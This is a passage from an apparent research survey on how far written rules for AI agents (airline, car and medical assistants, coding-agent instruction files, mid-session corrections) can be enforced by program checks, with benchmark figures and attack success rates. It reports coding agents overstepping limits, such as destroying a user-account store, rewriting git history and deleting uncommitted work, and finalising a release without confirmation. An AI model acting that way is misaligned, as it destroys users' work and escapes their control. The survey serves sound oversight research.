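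Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three general policies, so nobody had to write one for each request. But someone still has to decide which policy applies to each tool and which data to trust. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, point out that FIDES relies on people to assign its policies by hand. They add that when a plan breaks a policy, FIDES tries another plan or halts, and that it isn't clear how often it halts. Labelling data was also easier on AgentDojo than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but real users don't know which fields future attacks will use.

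PRUDENTIA prompts the user less often, which should reduce fatigue but doesn't make policies easier to maintain. FORGE tries to make policies easier to write by having a model translate ordinary sentences into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues then check that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text, though they say the translation has no formal guarantee. The one-line rule above for "send nothing outside the company" would pass both checks, but it would still allow a calendar invitation to a customer if nobody had specified in FORGE that an invitation counts as an external send.

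## Airline, car and medical assistants: how many written rules a program can enforce

NOMOS's compiler found candidate rules in six of the eight sections of an airline's policy. It remains unclear how much of such a policy a program could enforce if people wrote the checks themselves. Hong, She and colleagues, in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon study that they published in April 2026 and later revised, counted the rules for three agents with narrow jobs. One serves an airline's customers, one is a car's voice assistant, and one helps with electronic medical records. By their count, a program could enforce 93 of 126 rules, or 74%. (ActPlane's 74% is unrelated, since it is the share of unsafe tasks that its rules stopped.)

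A symbolic guardrail, in their terms, is a check run by ordinary program code, so it always gives the same result for the same input. They contrast it with guardrails that rely on a model's judgment, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

### Most safety tests state no rule to enforce

The researchers reviewed published benchmarks of agent safety and security to find out what people expect of agents. They searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that met their criteria. They sorted these by the information each gives the agent about safe behaviour.

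| What the benchmark tells the agent | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AgentHarm expects the agent to refuse to forge a passport, but never instructs it to put safety first | 49 |
| A general goal | Use tools "ONLY when absolutely necessary" | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for all tasks | Do not cancel and refund a flight that has already departed | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for one task | Ask permission before clicking "Create group" | 2 |
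| Too little information to classify | | 5 |

The first two rows make up 85% of the benchmarks. Some designers presumably leave the rule out to test whether the agent recognises harm unprompted, but a program can't enforce an unstated rule. It also can't enforce "absolutely necessary", because the phrase doesn't give a condition that the program can evaluate for each action.

A developer also can't always recover the rule from a benchmark's answer key. The researchers considered doing this for CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents that work with sales and customer records. In one task, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but in another it should answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both.

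All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for every task were for agents with narrow jobs. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules.

### How the count reaches 93 of 126

Four of those five benchmarks cover customer service. The airline policy comes from the most widely used of them, τ²-bench, and is the same policy that NOMOS compiled. The car assistant's policy comes from the fifth benchmark, CAR-bench.

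The medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, had no safety policy, so the researchers had models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and works back to rules that would prevent them, produced 5,138 more candidates. After sampling, merging and splitting these, the researchers added 38 to the policy.

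They then went through the policies statement by statement.

| Agent | Statements | Out of scope | Rules | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 69 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car | 18 | 0 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 88 | 31 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 100 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Many of the excluded statements only give information, such as that a user's profile contains an email address. Others concern the surrounding system, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently. In the medical policy, the model had invented some rules without regard to the available tools, so they could not be applied. Excluding all these statements is reasonable, but it raises the percentage considerably. The 93 enforceable rules are 41% of all the statements.

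### Six kinds of check

The researchers considered six ways to enforce a rule, and illustrate each with an airline agent:

| Check | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a call's arguments before the tool acts | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Restricts the form of the model's output | Reject anything that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
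| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of actions | Block all other tools until the authentication tool has succeeded |
| Information flow | Restricts where data may go | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Has a program, rather than the model, ask for consent | Ask the customer to confirm before cancelling a ticket |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

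API validation alone can enforce 61 of the 93 enforceable rules. Adding schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates raises the total to 88, or 95%. The researchers consider all four easy to build and run. The other five rules, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control. These policies mostly specify what a customer or patient is entitled to, which a program can look up. They are therefore weak evidence about whether systems like CaMeL are needed, because CaMeL's labels protect against hostile text in the agent's data.

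Even a simple check needs careful wording. The temporal example exempts the authentication tool itself, an exception that NOMOS's compiler once left out.

The ownership check has a subtler weakness because it relies on a customer ID that the agent supplies. The airline's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number, so the researchers added the customer's ID as an argument and compared it with the ticket owner's ID. They extended 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools in a similar way. If the agent can see the owner's ID in the reservation record, it can copy that ID into the call without verifying the customer's identity. NOMOS avoids this by never treating the agent's statements as facts.

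### Rules that need judgment

The other 33 rules fell into four groups:

- **Tone and manner.** The medical assistant, for example, has to stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgments. Deciding whether a sentence is neutral means interpreting it.
- **Not making things up.** The airline agent may pass on only information that came from the user or its tools. A program would have to recognise every factual claim in a reply and find its source.
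- **Following a procedure.** When booking a flight, the airline agent should get the customer's details before asking about the trip. A program could easily enforce the order of two tool calls, but these steps are questions in a conversation.
- **Common sense.** The airline policy reads, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." Somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

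A developer can sometimes enforce a procedure by redesigning the agent. For example, a booking could pass through two sub-agents, with the second starting only when the first has the customer's details. To catch invented facts, the researchers suggest using a second model as a judge, but this no longer guarantees that the rule is enforced.

An agent's reply to the user can also do harm without any tool call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In a test of malicious instructions, the checks cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But attacks that did harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without the checks. In the medical runs, the attacks that got through included manipulated diagnoses and advice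 that ignored allergies.

### Matching one word

Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace the compensation rule with a weaker one that a program can enforce. In the first version of their paper, the program blocks the compensation tools until the user mentions the word "compensation". In the revised version, the user's response has to match the word exactly. The two rules make different mistakes:

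| The customer writes | Asked for compensation? | Word appears anywhere | Message is exactly the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want compensation for my cancelled flight." | Yes | Allows | Blocks (over-blocking) |
| "What will you pay me for the cancelled flight?" | Yes | Blocks (over-blocking) | Blocks (over-blocking) |
| "I don't need compensation, just get me home." | No | Allows (under-blocking) | Blocks |
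| "My flight was cancelled and I'm stranded." | No | Blocks | Blocks |

The exact match is unlikely to allow an action it should block, but it also blocks almost every request phrased in ordinary language. The agent could tell customers which word to type, but that would come close to offering compensation unasked. A permanent "request compensation" button outside the conversation would avoid this problem, because a program could record the click without interpreting anything.

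The looser rule may still be good enough, because other rules limit the damage. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists the requirements in this airline policy. Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, only some customers qualify, and a reservation covers at most five passengers. A program can check all of this against the airline's records, so one wrongly allowed certificate would cost the airline at most $500. For a rule about deleting medical records, a developer should accept much more over-blocking to avoid wrongly allowing a single deletion.

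Developers already use keyword rules like these. Kang and colleagues report that the airline policy published with an earlier version of FORGE searches messages for words from hand-written lists, which can miss a request worded differently.

Both versions of the rule also restrict only tool calls. The original sentence forbids *offering* compensation, which an agent can do in a message without calling a tool. Such messages can cost a company money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

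### The experiment

Hong and colleagues then ran the three agents with and without enforcing the checks, always with the full policy in the prompt. A model played the user. In the runs without enforcement, the checks only recorded the calls they would have blocked.

When a check needed an extra argument, the researchers paused the agent just before its call and asked it to redo the call with that argument included. They used the second call only to check for a violation, then let the original proceed. If the agent couldn't supply the missing information, they counted the run as unsafe, so some of the recorded violations may reflect missing information rather than forbidden actions.

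| Agent | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, checks | Difference in completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | Not significant (p = 0.18) |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | Not significant (p = 1.00) |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Medical, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | Significant (p < 0.01) |
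| Medical, two general tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% | Not significant (p = 0.27) |

The two general tools let the agent compose any request to the records system. Both medical rows use the same comparison runs, in which the agent had the eight specific tools and the checks. The last row therefore compares runs that differ in their tools as well as in whether they had checks.

The researchers also had a model generate 391 medical tasks in which the user tries to trick the agent into breaking a rule, and tested a random sample of 50. Without checks, the agent broke a rule in 62% of these runs with the specific tools and 78% with the general ones.

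With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This follows from the design, because the same code defines a violation and blocks the call. The result is therefore not evidence that the code matches the written policy. In the NOMOS study, even the hand-written rule about basic economy tickets did not match it.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old, and newer models probably break fewer rules. Kang and colleagues tested three models on 24 airline tasks in which the right response was to refuse the customer. When the policy was only in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 23 of the tasks correctly in all four attempts, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so for 18.

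### Why checks can raise or lower task success

After examining the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent completes more tasks when a program refuses some of its actions because a refusal stops it from finishing with a wrong result. The agent can then see from the error message which rule it broke and try something else. The researchers did not test this explanation by removing the messages.

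Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without checks, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. When the program reported only that a call had not run, completion fell significantly, to 68.9% (p = 0.007). When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, completion was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from either of the other results.

With the hints, agents recovered more often, meeting the missing requirement and successfully repeating the action in 9.1% of refused cases, compared with 5.5% without hints. These results support part of the explanation, since a bare refusal does harm and giving a reason seems to undo some of it. But completion did not rise above the level without checks.

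How much a gate helps also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes a gate that a model compiled from the airline policy. With the gate, an agent using a large Qwen model completed 54% of tasks at the first attempt, up from 39%. The gate made no difference for an agent with a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On a different benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when an earlier instruction applied, and the gate relied on a model's judgment. The agent with the smaller model did worse when the gate enforced that judgment than when it had only the conversation.

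The checks also have to be right. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a competitor to their own system that turns a policy into Python checks. On the same airline policy, it lowered first-attempt success for all three models:

| Model | No checks | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 51.0% |

ToolGuard used model-generated checks and blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, many of them legitimate. Hong and colleagues wrote their checks by hand, but that may not explain the difference in results, because Yu and colleagues found no advantage in hand-written rules. Their agent completed 42.8% of airline tasks with 16 hand-written rules and 47.6% with the 10 that NOMOS compiled.

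The claim that checks don't reduce task success is therefore too broad. Checks seem to help when an agent often breaks a rule that a program can judge correctly. A careful model benefits little from checks, and incorrect ones greatly reduce its task success.

### How far the 74% carries

Hong and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because their list of six checks may be incomplete and another engineer might find a way to enforce a rule that they could not. Both reasons apply only to the 33 rules they rejected. If they wrongly accepted any of the 93 rules they counted as enforceable, the correct figure would be lower.

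The researchers judged for themselves which rules a program could enforce and settled borderline cases by discussion. They built checks for only 23 of the 34 medical rules they had accepted as enforceable. The benchmark already enforced one of the others, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. An expert could probably supply that knowledge, but overall only 83 of the 126 rules, or 66%, have working checks.

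The figure also depends heavily on the medical policy, which has the lowest share of enforceable rules. A model wrote that policy when asked for verifiable rules, and no medical expert reviewed it. In the other two policies, which came with their benchmarks, 59 of 69 rules (86%) are enforceable. A hospital's real policy might contain more rules that need judgment, or more fixed limits that a program can check.

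Kang and colleagues divided the airline's policy into 43 requirements and found that a checker could verify only 14 of them (33%) from the arguments of a call, compared with 82% in the Carnegie Mellon count. Much of the gap comes from which data the checker can use. By their labels, another 10 requirements need only a lookup, such as whether a ticket is basic economy, so a program with access to the airline's records could decide 24 of the 43 (56%).

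The other 19 depend on the conversation. A booking call can be identical whether or not the customer said "yes", so a checker that sees only the call must get one of the two cases wrong. A program that asks for the "yes" itself and records the answer can tell them apart. User confirmation and fixed wording can cover several of the 19 in this way. The two teams also divided the policy differently, so their percentages wouldn't match exactly even if they agreed about every sentence.

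A rule is also easier to enforce when fewer tools can be used to break it. Only one of the airline agent's tools sends compensation certificates, so a check in that tool covers every certificate. A coding agent with a shell can change a database through a command-line client, a script or the cloud provider's tools, so a rule restricting those changes needs checks in many more places.

The operator of an airline agent writes one policy for all its customers, so the work of thinking through each rule serves thousands of conversations, and the company can revise a rule when a check misfires. A user writes "Don't touch production" in the middle of a job, and the rule may apply only until the job is done. It resembles the task-specific rules that Hong and colleagues left out of their count because enforceability would depend entirely on the task. They see two ways to get such a rule into a program.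 A model can write it, which brings back the unreliability that the check was meant to remove, or the user can state it in verifiable form each time, which they consider impractical in most settings.

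## Coding-agent instruction files and mid-session corrections: how many can be enforced

Coding agents get standing rules from instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, and further rules from messages that users type while the agent works. Many of the files are public, so researchers have measured what share of the standing rules a program could enforce. Their answers range from about 4% to 83%, mainly because they asked different questions. No one seems to have published a count for corrections typed during a session.

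### 1,361 rules from 64 repositories

Zheng and colleagues collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular GitHub repositories in May 2026 to find out what ActPlane would have to enforce. A language model split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and people confirmed the labels on a sample of 100. Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 (about 64%) are rules that require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does, so they include instructions as well as restrictions. The rest describe the project.

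The researchers then sorted the rules by what a program would have to observe in order to check them:

| What a program would have to observe | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it can observe, because the rule concerns only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One event, such as a command, a file access or a network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
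| Several events, in a certain order or linked by data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The last three rows add up to 83%, the highest of the published figures. ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it can cover only the last two rows, or 45%. Enforcing a preference for `const` requires another kind of program, such as a linter, which searches source code for forbidden patterns.

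The 83% figure is also on the high side. One of the rules Zheng and colleagues place in the last row is "update docs when behavior changes". A program can detect that the code changed and the documentation didn't, but not whether the change affected the software's behaviour. It could reject every commit that changes code without changing documentation, but many of those commits would be harmless.

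Rules that involve several events are a minority, but 81% of the repositories contain at least one. A tool that checks each action separately would therefore leave at least one rule unenforced in most projects.

### What the rules leave out

A rule's text often lacks the details that a program needs to check it. "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify the command that runs the tests. Of the 1,127 rules that a program could check in principle, only 26.4% spell out their commands, paths and patterns. Another 64.2% depend on knowledge of the project, and 9.4% depend on the current task or on a permission that the user may have given, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval."

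These percentages leave out the rules that no program can observe. As shares of all 1,361 rules, they come to:

| What someone needs in order to write the check | Rules (approximate) | Share of all rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text of the rule | 298 | 22% |
| Knowledge of the project | 723 | 53% |
| Knowledge of the task or of the user's permission | 106 | 8% |
| No program could check the rule | 234 | 17% |

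"Don't touch production" would belong in the second row, because only someone who knows the project can list its live servers and say which branch deploys automatically.

Many of the 298 self-contained rules concern file contents, so ActPlane couldn't enforce them. Zheng and colleagues report that 42% of the file-content rules are self-contained. Subtracting those leaves the share that a program could enforce at system events, working from the text alone:

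$$0.264 \times \frac{1127}{1361} \;-\; 0.42 \times 0.38 \;\approx\; 0.219 - 0.160 \;=\; 0.059$$

This is about 6%, or some 80 rules, though the published percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.3%. Of the rules that involve several events, 95% need more context, so self-contained rules of that kind make up less than 1% of all rules. Nearly all of the 6% must be single-event rules like "Never push to main directly."

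Even that example is incomplete. A plain `git push` doesn't name a branch, so the checker has to look up which branch the agent is on.

The 6% is roughly what a translator could enforce there from the sentences alone. ActPlane can enforce more if someone who knows the project, or an agent that has read the repository, supplies the missing names. This information can be reused in later tasks, so a developer needs to list the production servers only once, for example. The 8% that depend on the task or on the user's permission need new information each time.

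### Security rules and Claude Code's own controls

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined the security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and asked whether Claude Code already offers a control that enforces each one without added code. Yan counted permission rules, permission modes and sandbox settings as controls, but not hooks, because hooks rely on either a program the developer must supply or a model's judgment.

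A control matches a rule only if it covers the whole rule, including the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who has to approve it. A control that also blocks many safe actions doesn't count as a match. For example, a deny rule matches "Do not run rails credentials" because it can block exactly that command, but no control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens" because no permission rule reads the contents of a commit.

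Yan found the files through GitHub's code search in August 2026. A simple program picked out 4,661 lines and sentences that contained words such as "must", "never" or "only". Claude Sonnet 5 then marked 870 of them as security rules, and 144 of those (16.6%) as having a matching control. Yan told the model to count doubtful cases as matches, so this figure is likely too high.

To check the model's work, two security practitioners each labelled the same 180 passages without seeing the other's answers or the model's. The model had labelled 60 of these passages as unrelated to security, 60 as security rules without a match and 60 as security rules with one. After settling their disagreements, the practitioners accepted only 21 of the model's 60 matches and found no matches that it had missed. The model had also missed about a third of the security rules. Scaling these results up to the full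 set gives about 50 matches among roughly 1,150 security rules, or 4.4%.

| Standard for a match | Rules with a match | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own labels | 16.6% | 12.5% to 21.4% |
| One practitioner, accepting any control that can target the rule's command, path or domain | 14.3% | 7.6% to 23.4% |
| Both practitioners after settling disagreements, with the whole rule covered | 4.4% | 2.6% to 6.7% |

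Before settling their disagreements, the practitioners agreed on whether a passage was a security rule 90% of the time. Both considered 115 passages to be security rules, and for 111 of these they agreed on whether a control matched. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for the first judgment and 0.89 for the second. Yan notes that both practitioners followed the same written guide. Their agreement shows that other people could reproduce the labels, but not that the guide's criteria are correct.

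The practitioners rejected the model's matches for four reasons:

| Why no control covers the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule has a condition that a pattern can't express | "run npm publish only when cutting a release" |
| The rule concerns the contents of a file or commit, not its location | "never commit secrets" |
| The rule depends on the meaning of an action or the state of a system | "the backend reads but never writes `portfolio.locked_amount`" |
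| The rule restricts which data may leave, but the control only restricts where data may go | "only LLM API calls leave the network" |

The first reason is debatable. Yan lists "commit and push only when asked" as having a match because an ask rule makes Claude Code request approval before running the git command. But an ask rule on `npm publish` would work in much the same way, since the developer knows whether a release is under way. A developer who accepts an approval prompt in such cases would count more matches than one who applies the strict standard.

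The count also misses rules that don't contain the chosen words. One practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules, of which the program had picked up 63 (66.3%). Many of the 32 missed rules were statements rather than commands, or were spread across a heading and the text below it. The missed rules may have matching controls more or less often than the rules the program found.

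The result also depends on the choice of files. In a separate collection of 701 `CLAUDE.md` files, the model found a match for 25.1% of security rules, although nobody checked those labels by hand.

Developers can't tell from a rule's wording whether it has a matching control. By the model's labels, 23% of rules with "never" had one, as did 19% of those with "do not" and 7% of those with "must", but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Yan's main complaint is that neither the file nor Claude Code shows developers which rules have a matching control. Showing this beside each rule would be a fairly small change, and it would at least keep developers from relying on "never" rules that aren't enforced.

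### Checks on the finished files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) gives a third count, of instructions that a program could check by reading the files an agent had changed. A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of instruction files and classified 6,552 of them (44.0%) as meeting three conditions: they were explicit, described a concrete action and left evidence in the changed files. The model overcounted the instructions that left such evidence. In a sample that a researcher checked by hand, only 585 of 2,114 instructions (27.7%) met all three conditions.

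The team then had another small model write a checking script for each of the 6,552 instructions, and accepted scripts for 4,123 of them. An accepted script had to pass at least two of ten generated tests and largely agree with another script written independently. These requirements are weak, and many of the scripts report compliance whenever they find no violation. But a stronger model could probably have written usable scripts for more of the instructions.

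"Run the linter" doesn't count as checkable in this study, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it. ActPlane can observe that command as it runs, but it can't check "Prefer const over let", because the evidence is in the file and not in any system event. A project that used both methods could therefore check more of its rules than either method covers alone. But a script that reads finished files runs only after the agent has acted, so it can stop someone from merging a bad commit but can't prevent the deletion of a database.

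### Why 4% and 83% can both be right

Zheng and colleagues and Yan provide figures for three separate questions:

| Question | Answer | Rules counted |
|---|---|---|
| Could any program decide whether the agent followed the rule? | 83% | All rules in 64 popular repositories |
| Could someone write the check from the rule's text alone? | 22%, or about 6% for checks on system events | The same rules |
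| Does Claude Code already offer a matching control? | 4.4% under the strict standard, up to 16.6% under looser ones | Security rules in 481 `CLAUDE.md` files |

The count by Voria and colleagues answers the first question only for programs that read finished files. Hong and colleagues' 74% figure for airline, car and medical assistants also answers the first question.

These figures come from different sets of rules, so they don't show one set being narrowed step by step, and the 6% and the 4.4% are close only by coincidence. Zheng and colleagues counted rules of every kind in well-known projects, which had a median of about 20,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Yan counted only security rules, and 58% of the repositories they came from had no stars.

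Yan's data may help explain the difference between the low figures and the high one. The model also recorded a reason for each security rule without a matching control. By its labels, added code could check 51.3% of the 870 rules, 20.8% needed open-ended judgment, and 11.4% depended on information that Claude Code couldn't see. Adding the 16.6% that the model considered already covered brings the share that a program could decide to about 68%, which is much closer to 83% than to 4.4%. Nobody checked these reasons by hand, and Yan warns against reading the 51.3% as the part of the gap that code could close. But if the reasons are even roughly right, most of the unmatched rules could be enforced, though no ready-made control exists for them.

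The answers can differ even for a single sentence, such as "Don't touch production." A program can check most of this restriction once someone has listed what counts as production, but the sentence doesn't include that list. No built-in control covers the whole restriction, so it would probably fail Yan's strict standard. Yet the deny rules in the running example stopped most of the forbidden actions, so a restriction may still be worth enforcing in part when no control matches it exactly.

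The most useful figure for a developer with a rules file may be that 53% of rules need knowledge of the project. Much of the work of enforcing rules is writing down what people on the team already know.

### What developers push back against

Corrections are harder to study than standing rules because they make sense only as part of a conversation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes of misalignment, defined as breakdowns that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected. One pass with GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second discarded those the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

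In 38.3% of the episodes, the agent violated an explicit constraint from the developer, and in 10.2% it went beyond the scope of the request. These figures can't be used to estimate how many corrections a program could enforce. They also can't be added together, because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label.

The constraint label covers different kinds of demands. Some developers told the agent to mark a task as done only after they had approved it. A program could enforce this by refusing to change the task's status until the developer approved it. In another episode, the developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, but the agent built a full migration workflow. A program could limit the number of files the agent changed, but it couldn't determine whether a change was minimal for that task.

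One of the worst episodes involved Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud resources from a written configuration. A developer wanted help with passwordless login. The agent's configuration change replaced the store of user accounts, which destroyed existing users' data, and the agent then prepared changes that would have deleted the store again. Tang and colleagues label this as a violated constraint, but they also write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. There may have been no written restriction to enforce before the first deletion. Afterwards the rule was obvious, and it could be enforced because Terraform can list its planned changes before it makes them. A program could reject any plan that deletes or replaces the account store.

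The overreach label is no better a guide to whether a correction can be enforced. In one episode, a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", and the agent changed the slide format instead of explaining. The developer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape". This correction describes the result the developer wanted but doesn't forbid any specific action. A mode that blocks edits would have prevented the mistake, but only if someone had recognised the first message as a question and turned the mode on.

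The sample also includes only failures that developers complained about. It excludes cases where an agent obeyed a constraint or a developer repaired the damage without complaining, so the 38.3% is not the rate at which agents break constraints.

The study is more useful for deciding which corrections matter most. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the git history and deleted uncommitted work. A harness can hold such actions until the user approves them. So even if a program could enforce only a small share of corrections, it might prevent some of the most damaging mistakes. This conclusion is tentative because there were so few such episodes and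 the model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample.

### Why pushback isn't a count of restrictions

Some of those sessions came from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collects logs that developers agreed to publish. By September 2026 it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts.

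Baumann and colleagues divide pushback other than interruptions into corrections, rejections and failure reports. Their correction category includes messages that supply missing facts or change the plan, as well as those that change what the agent may do. The first four messages below are examples from their instructions to the labelling model, and the last comes from the running example.

| Message | Does it restrict later actions? | Could a program enforce it? |
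|---|---|---|
| "actually the API uses POST not GET" | No, it corrects a fact | There is no restriction to enforce |
| "on second thought, skip the tests" | No, it lifts a requirement | A program could remove an existing rule |
| "undo that" | Not clearly, because it only reverses a past action | A program could restore the files, but may not know whether to forbid a second attempt |
| "you changed the wrong file" | Perhaps | Yes, if someone identifies the file and the user wants it left alone |
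| "leave the billing tables alone" | Yes | Yes, once someone lists the billing tables |

The second message is particularly difficult for a system that turns corrections into rules. If the harness blocks commits until the tests pass, the user's correction should loosen the policy, and the harness has to be sure the message came from the user.

A message can also set a restriction without being labelled as pushback. Baumann and colleagues told the labelling model to treat a message as ordinary if it reads like a standalone next step and shows no negative reaction. A user who calmly types "don't push until I've reviewed this" has set a new restriction, but the model would probably not label the message as pushback.

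Interruptions are even harder to interpret. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. One could infer the restriction "edit only this file" or "don't install anything", but the user typed neither.

The labels are approximate. The model Baumann and colleagues used agreed with the human labels on 67 of 100 messages when choosing among the four categories, and on 79 when deciding only whether a message was pushback.

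### The nearest thing to a count

No published study appears to sort mid-session corrections by whether a program could enforce them. The closest work is *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that learns lasting preferences from corrections. The system chooses one of four outcomes for each preference: a program can check it, a language model can check it, the agent can receive it as guidance without any check, or the system can leave it inactive because its meaning is unclear.

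Counting how many corrections received each outcome would nearly answer the question, but the main experiments measure how often agents violate a user's preferences in later tasks. The count would also underestimate what programs can check, because TellOnce's program checks can only look for required fields in a structured reply, enforce a word limit, or compare one value with a fixed one. They also apply only to preferences that hold everywhere, without conditions or exceptions. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" is limited to one project, so TellOnce would need a language model to check it, although an ordinary program could compare the list of dependencies before and after an edit.

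TellOnce also doesn't store restrictions that apply only to the current task, such as Zhou and colleagues' example "for this refactor only, add no dependencies". Leaving these out makes sense for a system meant to remember preferences, but many of the restrictions users type during a session are of this kind.

Zhou and colleagues took 142 cases from one developer's transcripts in which an agent's behaviour had conflicted with a correction, and built a test with 29 preference checks from some of them. Six models satisfied 55.0% of the checks on average when the prompt contained all the developer's preferences as text, and 70.1% when the system selected the relevant preferences, gave each one explicit criteria and checked the agent's behaviour against them. The models still failed about 30% of the checks, so this kind of checking is far from a guarantee, at least for preferences about tidiness,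 workflow and style.

### A labelling study that could answer the question

Researchers could produce the missing count from logs like those in SWE-chat. They would have to sample from all user messages, since neither the pushback labels nor the misalignment episodes capture every restriction. For each message, two annotators working separately would answer these questions:

1. Does the message forbid a later action or allow it only under a condition? If it doesn't, the annotators record what it does instead, such as supplying a fact, reporting an error or lifting an earlier rule.
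2. How long does the restriction last: for one action, for the task, for the session or indefinitely?
3. Could a program decide each relevant action, and would it need to observe one event, several events or the contents of files?
4. Where are the missing details? They may be in the message, earlier in the conversation or in the repository, or only the user may know them.
5. Did the user's harness offer a control that would have applied from the next action?
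6. Had the agent already done the damage when the user typed the message?

The third, fourth and fifth answers would give separate percentages for questions that the studies of instruction files also answer separately. The sixth matters because a program might enforce a correction perfectly but too late, as it would have at PocketOS.

The labelling study should use the unfiltered logs, because the choice of sessions would affect the result. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into repeatable tests, with a simulated user who makes the original user's corrections when they become relevant. It excluded sessions whose main result depended on deployment, private credentials or live services, because those can't be reproduced locally. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the sessions in which a user is most likely to type "don't touch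 production".

It would also need a lot of messages. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $e$ at 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

restrictions. For a margin of five percentage points, this is at most 385, which it reaches when $p$ is one half. If one message in 20 contained a restriction, which is only a guess, the annotators would have to read about 7,700 messages to find that many. Messages from the same user also tend to be alike, and about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from a single repository, so the real number would be higher.

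A model could select likely restrictions first, as in Yan's study, but its mistakes would need careful weighting. In that study, each passage sampled from the group marked unrelated to security represented 63 passages in the full set, so a single overlooked rule in that group could noticeably change the final percentage.

Labels alone wouldn't show whether the rules worked, so the researchers could write a rule for each restriction that seemed enforceable and run it against the agent's later tool calls, which SWE-chat records. They would count the forbidden calls it missed and the acceptable calls it blocked. Yu and colleagues used a similar replay to find a faulty rule about overdue bills. The method becomes less reliable after the first blocked call, because a real agent would have received the refusal and might have acted differently.

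Annotators would still have to guess what the user meant, and users know that better. When a user types a restriction, a harness could draft a rule, show which recent or planned actions it would block, and prompt the user to confirm or reject it. The user's answer would settle the meaning for that session. If users agreed to share their answers, researchers would also get more reliable labels than they could produce from old transcripts.
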